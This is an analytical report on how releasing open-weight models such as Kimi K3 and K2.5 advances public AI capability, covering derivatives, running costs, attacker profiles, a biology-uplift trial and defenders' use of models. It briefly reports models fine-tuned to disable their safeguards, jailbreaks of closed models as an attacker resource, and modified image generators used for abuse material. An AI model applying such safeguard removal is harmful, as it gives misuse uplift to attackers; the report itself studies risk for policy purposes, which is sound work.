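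Moonshot also reports that the share of false claims fell from 23.4% to 8.3% on a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But Maier points out that the company did not disclose how much compute the extra training took or what data it used, so outsiders can't calculate a compute-equivalent gain. Some of the improvement may come from longer answers. According to Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens on the index's ten tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

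None of this counts toward the advance from publishing K3's weights, because Moonshot could have built K3.1 Pro from K3 without publishing K3. But it indicates how much K3's first scores understated what a skilled user might get from the weights. Anyone with enough computing power, suitable training tasks and enough skill could have started the same kind of training in July. Few organisations have all three, and most people had to wait for K3.1 Pro.

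### A commercial product built on Kimi K2.5

Cursor, a coding platform that SpaceX bought in August 2026, is a clearer example of outsiders improving a released model. In early 2026, the company turned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into a specialised programming model, and its research team explains how in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

Cursor first continued pre-training the released model on data that was mostly code. It then fine-tuned the model briefly on programming tasks and ran large-scale reinforcement learning in a simulation of its product, with the same tools its customers use. It rewarded the model mainly for solving the task, and also for good coding style and clear communication. Cursor penalized length as well, which trained the model to finish easy requests quickly and spend more time on hard ones.

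The table gives scores from Cursor's test setup and the scores Moonshot published for K2.5. GLM-5 is a rival open-weight model from Z.AI.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5, according to Moonshot | GLM-5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | not reported | 42.7 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 59.6 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 66.9 | 73.7 |

CursorBench's tasks come from the work of Cursor's own engineers. The requests are short and vague, and a typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in the SWE-bench tests. The 25-point gain put Composer 2 between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. However, Cursor trained the model in the same environment it used for testing, so part of the gain probably comes from learning to use Cursor's tools.

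On SWE-bench Multilingual, which asks models to fix bugs in several programming languages, the gain is 8.6 points if both models use Cursor's setup, but only 0.7 points if K2.5's score is the one Moonshot measured. For that kind of work, running the unmodified K2.5 in a better program might have achieved almost as much as the extra training.

GLM-5 came out within three weeks of K2.5 and did better on all three tests than K2.5 did before Cursor trained it. Cursor chose K2.5 after testing its knowledge of code and its ability to keep track of a program's state, and considering how efficiently it would run. If K2.5 had stayed closed, Cursor could probably have built a similar model on GLM-5 only a few weeks later, though that model might have cost more to run.

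Cursor also kept Composer 2's weights to itself. Programmers could use the model through Cursor's product, but nobody outside the company could download or modify it, so it did not raise the public capability floor. Only K2.5 and a fairly detailed description of the method were public.

### How many derivatives are better?

Most derivative models that anyone can download are on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family relationships among its 1.86 million models. In one typical family, IBM's Granite 3.1 has 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from it, 13 are compressed copies and five are fine-tuned versions. Merged models are much rarer than other kinds of derivative.

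Many of the changes in derivative models are unrelated to capability. Derivatives tend to support fewer languages than their parents and focus on English. About 23% have a different listed task from their parent, and about 15% have a different licence, sometimes a looser one than the original developer allowed. Their documentation is on average about half as long as their parents'.

Some groups now specialise in compressing and repackaging models that others have released. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads of 851,000 models and found that the use of quantisation, a form of compression, had grown fivefold. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, the most popular publisher was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models. It had 16.4% of the downloads, compared with DeepSeek's 9.6%.

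People build most derivatives on a few model families. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which excludes most repackaged copies, 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were built on Alibaba's Qwen models and 11% on Meta's Llama. Qwen's share had been 1% two years earlier. Much of Qwen's popularity comes from small models that are cheap to run and modify. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, but none of them has recently led the general index. Moonshot's enormous models did much more to advance the best publicly available capability. The number of derivatives built on a release is therefore a poor guide to how far it advanced that capability.

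The best evidence on how often derivatives improve capability is *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026), which tested just over 2,000 models from four families on 2,500 questions about science, general knowledge, language, mathematics and programming. The shares below are calculated from the rank of each family's best official version.

| Family | Models tested | Share that beat the best official version | Best official score | Best derivative's score |
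|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 280 | 22% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 479 | 12% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 617 | 6.5% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 650 | 4.5% | 78.3% | 79.1% |

A derivative picked at random scored 11 to 18 points lower than the best official version. Many derivatives may still serve their purpose, because someone who trains a model to write fiction in Portuguese may not care about its mathematics. The tests also cut answers off at 512 tokens or fewer, which penalises models that reason at length. But the sample favoured popular models, which may be better than average.

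On a test of 2,500 questions, chance can easily shift a score by 0.8 points, so the best of 650 Qwen2.5 7B models may be no better than Alibaba's own. Mistral's 14-point gain is far too large to be due to chance.

Gains in one skill can be larger. One little-known derivative of Llama 3.1 8B solved 96.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for the official version. A 3-billion-parameter derivative of Qwen2.5 solved 89.0% of the same problems, almost matching the official model more than twice its size.

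Few people benefit from these models, because few people find them. More than 90% of the best derivatives had no documentation of the skill they were good at, and most models in these families get no more than 15 downloads a month. Kahana and colleagues developed a quick way to search for the best ones. It tests every model on the same few questions, keeps the best 100 and tests those on progressively more questions. With an average of 50 questions per model, it usually finds one of the top three or four. Anyone can obtain the best derivatives in principle, but they are very hard to find without a search like this.

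### When everyone gets the same improvement

An improvement to a released model lengthens its advance only if the same work would have improved the alternatives less. In the earlier made-up example, the release scores 110 against an old floor of 100, and rivals reach 105 after two months and 112 after five. If a new fine-tuning method adds eight points to all of them, the released model scores 118 and the two-month rival scores 113, so the lead is still five points.

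The table gives the area between the two floors for different improvements, assuming that people can make them immediately and that the five-month rival still overtakes the released model.

| Points added to the old best, the two-month rival and the released model | Resulting scores | Point-months |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 and 0 | 100, 105 and 110 | 35 |
| 8, 8 and 8 | 108, 113 and 118 | 35 |
| 8, 8 and 12 | 108, 113 and 122 | 55 |
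| 10, 7 and 4 | 110, 112 and 114 | 14 |

Equal improvements leave the area at 35 point-months but move the advance to higher levels. Suppose a dangerous use becomes practical at 115. The released model scores only 110, so the release has no effect on that use without the fine-tuning method. With the method, the released model reaches 115 at once, while the public would otherwise have waited five months for the improved version of the 112 model. A developer that tests only the original model would miss this. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level known to be dangerous.

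The comparison also needs to include improved versions of the alternative models, which OpenAI's study of gpt-oss left out. If people have already raised the previous best model's score to 108, a new model that scores 110 without modification adds only two points on the day it is released.

### Do better models gain more?

The evidence is mixed on whether weaker or stronger models gain more from others' work. In tests by Kahana and colleagues, weaker models gained more. The official version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 22.7 points higher than that of Mistral 7B, but the gap was only 9.5 points between the best derivatives made by others. Mistral 7B dates from 2023 and probably had much less post-training than Qwen2.5, so there was more left for others to do. Qwen2.5 also had less room to improve because it was closer to the maximum score.

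DeepSeek's experiments suggest that larger models gain more from reinforcement learning. R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME, while Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter base model gained at most 47 and the two smallest of DeepSeek's own models gained nothing. Davidson and colleagues also found that some techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, help larger models more or work only above a certain size.

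Cursor ran a more controlled test before building Composer 2. It gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model different amounts of further pre-training on code, then trained all three with the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after the first stage also did better at the end. This means a better base keeps an advantage, though not necessarily that the advantage grows.

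A possible reason is that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that a base model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, about 86% of the measured change inside a model occurred in the first 50 training steps and mostly affected how it formatted its answers. Another 2,000 steps raised its accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the researchers consider a modest but real improvement in reasoning. If short training mostly draws out existing abilities, it can achieve more with a more capable base model.

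Cursor's results suggest that long reinforcement learning runs can do more than make a model choose its best existing solution more reliably. If that were the only effect, the chance of at least one success in many attempts would hardly change, but for Composer 2 it rose along with the average score.

These findings are compatible if fine-tuning mainly does what the original developer left undone, while large-scale reinforcement learning depends more on the quality of the base. Derivatives would then add most to a release's advance when the base is much stronger than any public alternative and the developer has done little post-training. V3-Base fits this description well. For a small model with several close rivals, later improvements probably add little, since people can improve the rivals in nearly the same ways.

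### Tools and habits

The equal-gain argument also assumes that people can improve the alternatives just as quickly. But a new rival may have none of the compressed versions, training code and adapters that a popular model has, and no users who have already solved the common problems.

In the made-up case, suppose people can improve the released model and the old best immediately, but each rival's eight-point improvement takes three months because the tools don't exist yet. Without the release, the public would have 108 until month five, then 113 until month eight. With it, the public has 118 throughout. The area is then 10 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 65 point-months, nearly twice the original 35, although every model eventually gains the same amount.

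People can keep using a released model for much longer than three months. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that many organisations set up an open model once and never replace it if it works well enough. Researchers also settle on a default model, formerly Llama and now Qwen, and what they learn from it influences later models. About a tenth of new derivatives in early 2026 were still built on Llama, although Meta had released few models in the previous year.

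A popular release may still have been easy to replace. If Meta had kept Llama closed, many of the same people might have built their tools around Mistral or Qwen instead. Lambert also sees a general shortage of good post-training methods for specialised business tasks, which limits what most people can do with any open model.

A company with its own training methods depends less on the community around a particular model. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. If Cursor phases them out, the time it needs to match Composer 2 on another base model will directly measure how much it depended on Kimi K2.5.

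## Who gains most from an open release

The same open release can be very useful to one organisation and almost useless to another. Cursor had the staff and money to turn Kimi K2.5 into a commercial product. Most programmers could not have run it, and Anthropic already had better models of its own.

An actor's uplift from a release is what it can do with the release minus what it could do with its best alternative. That alternative might be a closed service, an older open-weight model, a model the actor trains or steals, or human experts. If the alternative is at least as good as the release, the uplift is zero. In months,

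advance for an actor = date it would otherwise reach a level − date it can use the release at that level,

or zero if the result is negative.

The time a particular user gains from a release can differ from the counterfactual advance, which considers only open-weight models and ignores the time people need to get one working. A company that already pays for an equally good closed model gains no time. An organisation gains more months than the general public if the next equally good open model is too big for its machines.

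| Actor | Likely best alternative | What limits its use of the release |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Its own models | The release is usually weaker than what it has |
| Smaller laboratory | An older open model, or training its own | Computing power for further training |
| Government with its own computing centres | Training, buying or stealing a model | Distrust of foreign weights |
| Government without them | Closed services, smaller open models | Chips and trained staff |
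| Company | Closed services | Running costs, licence terms |
| University researchers | Older or smaller open models | Chips |
| Organised criminals | Older open models, jailbroken closed ones, hired experts | Skill and time |
| Lone novice | Web searches, closed services, small open models | Hardware, and the knowledge to judge an answer |
| Defender | Closed services, security tools, its own experts | How fast it can install fixes |

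Only the strongest actors can realistically steal a model's weights if the developer doesn't publish them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes a safety policy in which Google DeepMind expects people with low to medium resources to gain the most help with weapons of mass destruction, but thinks they are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. An open release lets these people get the weights without stealing them.

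### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but the computers running it have to keep all of them in memory, which takes 1.56 terabytes. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommends eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips. With Nvidia's smaller B200, it takes at least 16. Moonshot, the model's developer, recommended 64 or more chips, according to the cloud company Northflank.

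K3 also runs on older chips. Hyperstack, a cloud company, reports in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) that it ran the model on 32 H100s the day after the weights came out. The download took about 32 minutes, and the model was ready eleven minutes after launch. Together the chips cost $64 an hour at the spot price, a lower rate that lets the provider take the machines back when it needs them. At that price, $1,000 pays for about 16 hours and $50,000 for about a month. Buying 32 H100s at roughly $40,000 each, the price Zhang gives, would cost about $1.28 million.

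Someone who only wants to ask K3 questions can pay a company that hosts it. Thunder Compute, which rents out chips, lists hosted access at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. In vLLM's tests, K3 generated 118 tokens a second for a single user without an optional speed-up. An hour of output at that rate is about 425,000 tokens and would cost $6.40, plus the input. Renting the 32 chips costs ten times as much, so it makes sense only for people who serve many users at once, need privacy or want to change the model.

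Heavy users can save money by running K3 themselves. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that coding sessions on Nvidia's newer chips cost 7 to 10 cents per million tokens. Most of those tokens are earlier parts of a session that the chips don't have to reprocess, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the $15. Businesses also have to check Moonshot's licence, which isn't a standard open-source one.

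Hosting lets people with no technical skill use K3 within minutes. A host can refuse requests and keep records, as a closed developer can. But anyone with the weights and the chips can become a host, so a customer turned away by one host can look for another.

Some institutions that can run Kimi K2.6 on their own hardware can't run K3 on it. *Discoverer's Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, explains how to run a compressed K2.6 on one machine with eight chips. The model needs about 640 of the machine's 1,128 gigabytes of memory. K3 doesn't fit, so a ministry or university with one such machine gained nothing directly from K3's weights unless it could rent more chips.

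Running costs fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $64 today would cost $6 to $13 in a year, probably on a newer and smaller model.

### How soon a gaming computer is enough

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that people with a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090 (under $2,500), could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card can hold models with up to about 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones to particular benchmarks, so the wait for equally useful models may be somewhat longer.

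More recent figures suggest that the wait has not grown. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the index score of the best model a laptop can run doubled every 10.7 months up to May 2026, while the hardware barely changed. The latest of these models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters. Even at two bits per weight it takes up 71 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of an RTX 5090, so the report's definition of ordinary hardware is more generous than Epoch AI's.

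Osman (2026) predicted in *The Desktop Frontier* that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on a single gaming card in roughly 18 months. Only two months later, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index. At four bits per weight, it takes up less than half of the card's 32 gigabytes. If GLM-5.2 was two to three and a half months behind the closed frontier, like other record-setting open models of 2026 on that index, then Qwen 3.8 27B was about four to six months behind. Either Osman's prediction was far too cautious or the small model is weaker in real use than its score suggests, which Epoch AI's warning makes plausible.

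Meta released an open model for consumer graphics cards in August too, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer (Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* (2026)). Larger models can run on small machines, but slowly. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, reports on a program that ran a 1.5-terabyte model with only 25 gigabytes of memory. The program might be fast enough for a single question, but it would be far too slow for an agent that has to take thousands of steps.

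The release of a model like K3 matters to the owner of a gaming card mainly if other developers use it to make better small models sooner than they otherwise would have.

### Describing who might misuse a model

Safety policies seldom describe attackers in enough detail to estimate the attackers' uplift. Zhang, who wrote the taxonomy as a master's project at Tsinghua University, compared the policies of twelve AI developers. Many use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and at least three don't describe an attacker at all. The company Magic was unusually specific about hacking, imagining a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and uses $1 million worth of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little of this kind.

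Zhang proposes describing each potential attacker by six attributes, with four or five levels each:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts for existing services | Makes breakthroughs in AI |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant | Has mastered the field |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a few | An institution of 100 or more |
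| Operational infrastructure | Public resources | Large dedicated facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months |

Open weights are especially relevant to people at the intermediate levels of technical sophistication. Those at the second level can run a model themselves, and those at the fourth can change its weights.

The financial levels are based partly on the costs of past attacks. In a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. That amount would now rent enough chips to run K3 for about a month. Some small groups could therefore afford to run a large model, though they would have less money for everything else they need.

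Zhang works through two examples. The first is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000, and plans for several months. This person already knows the subject, so AI would help mostly with planning. A test of the model should therefore give planning tasks to people with doctorates, not a quiz to undergraduates. The second is a criminal group of five that has $50,000 to $1 million, good technical skills and little knowledge of its targets, and wants results within a week. AI would help this group most by filling gaps in its knowledge.

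The criminals can easily afford to run K3, but a week is very little time to fine-tune it, so they would probably use the model as released or a version someone else had modified. The graduate's profile is less clear. Zhang places this person at the second level of technical sophistication, which means they can run a model, but also describes them as having little experience beyond ordinary consumer services. Someone like that would need a hosting service or a small model.

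The taxonomy usefully makes such assumptions visible, but it has no attribute for the AI models an attacker can already use. Two groups with identical profiles would get very different uplift if one already had a jailbreak that worked on Claude.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with this kind of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

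The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers stated the goals but gave no instructions, and the judges didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which is no significant difference. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group finished the task about six days sooner.

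So few people completed all three core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

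The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and beginners had trouble recognising the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone. But Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written biosecurity questions as novices with only the internet.

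We can't infer from the trial how much the models of late 2026 would help. The participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer of the mistakes that held people back. The trial also provides little evidence about skilled users, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Because the participants had a stocked laboratory, the trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues say their results shouldn't be used to estimate the worst case.

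The comparison group is also the wrong one for measuring the uplift from a release, because it had no AI. A novice in 2026 who doesn't get a new open model still has the older ones, and the new model's uplift over those will usually be smaller than its uplift over a search engine.

### Does the middle gain most?

One hypothesis is that actors in the middle gain most, because they can adapt a strong model but can't afford to train one. Leading laboratories don't need the release, and novices can't do much with it. OpenAI assumed an attacker from this middle group when it tested gpt-oss. The group also includes smaller laboratories, such as Thinking Machines Lab, and university researchers, who can't examine the inside of a closed model however much they pay. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model near the frontier.

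But an actor can use a release heavily without gaining much time from it. Cursor is an excellent example of a middle actor, yet without the release it could probably have started from GLM-5 a few weeks later. Most companies skilled enough to adapt a model can also buy a better closed one.

People shut out of closed services may gain more, whatever their skill. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, for instance, though Chinese companies' own services reduce that loss. Others are shut out because of what they want to do. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A user who gets the images needs no laboratory or further expertise to do harm.

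People who lack the skill to modify a model can use a modified version once someone else shares it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. The middle group may therefore gain most in the first few weeks after a release, with its advantage shrinking as others download the models it has modified.

### Defenders who need a model that won't refuse

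Hugging Face also doesn't fit the hypothesis well. It has plenty of skilled staff and could afford closed services, but it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach. A likely reason is that defenders have to ask many of the same questions as attackers. They may need a model to explain exactly how an intruder's program breaks in. GLM-5.2 suited this work because it refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, according to The Next Web. A defender with the weights can also keep confidential records on its own machines.

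GLM-5.2 probably contributed less than this story suggests, because Kimi K2.6 was already public and the two models scored close to each other on Epoch AI's general index. However, GLM-5.2 may have been better at security work.

Defenders also have alternatives that criminals lack. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its restricted Mythos model to secure their software. An organisation with that access had little need for GLM-5.2. A hospital without access had more to gain in principle, but it may not have anyone who can run the model or install a fix quickly. Specialised tools could help such organisations more than a large general model. Cisco, for example, has released Antares, a family of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities.

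### One release, three actors

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November 2026. By Raschka's measure, an equally good closed model was already on sale. Suppose three organisations want a model of this level for long programming tasks:

- A software company can buy Claude.
- A research institute can't use closed services, but it can rent enough chips to run K3.1 Pro unchanged.
- A second institute, also shut out, needs to fine-tune the model. It already has working code for Kimi K3, so it can adapt K3.1 Pro in 14 days. A rival model with a different design would take it 60 days.

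The organisations and their preparation times are invented. The date of the next equally good open model is unknown, so the table uses two possibilities. The first, 31 December, assumes the typical wait of 57 days. The second, 23 February, is when Amazon would catch up if it improved as fast as the closed frontier did.

| Actor | First use of K3.1 Pro | Advance if a rival matches it on 31 December | Advance if a rival matches it on 23 February |
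|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Not needed | 0 | 0 |
| Institute that runs it unchanged | 4 November | 57 days (1.9 months) | 111 days (3.6 months) |
| Institute that fine-tunes it | 18 November | 103 days (3.4 months) | 157 days (5.2 months) |

The 103 days are the 57-day wait plus 60 days to adapt the rival, minus the 14 days needed to adapt K3.1 Pro. If the second institute had no code for Kimi K3 and needed 60 days for either model, its advance would fall to 57 days, the same as the first institute's.

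The company's gain is zero only for work that Claude will do. If the company needed to analyse an intruder's code and every closed service refused, it would gain the same 57 or 111 days as the first institute, provided no older open model was good enough for the job.
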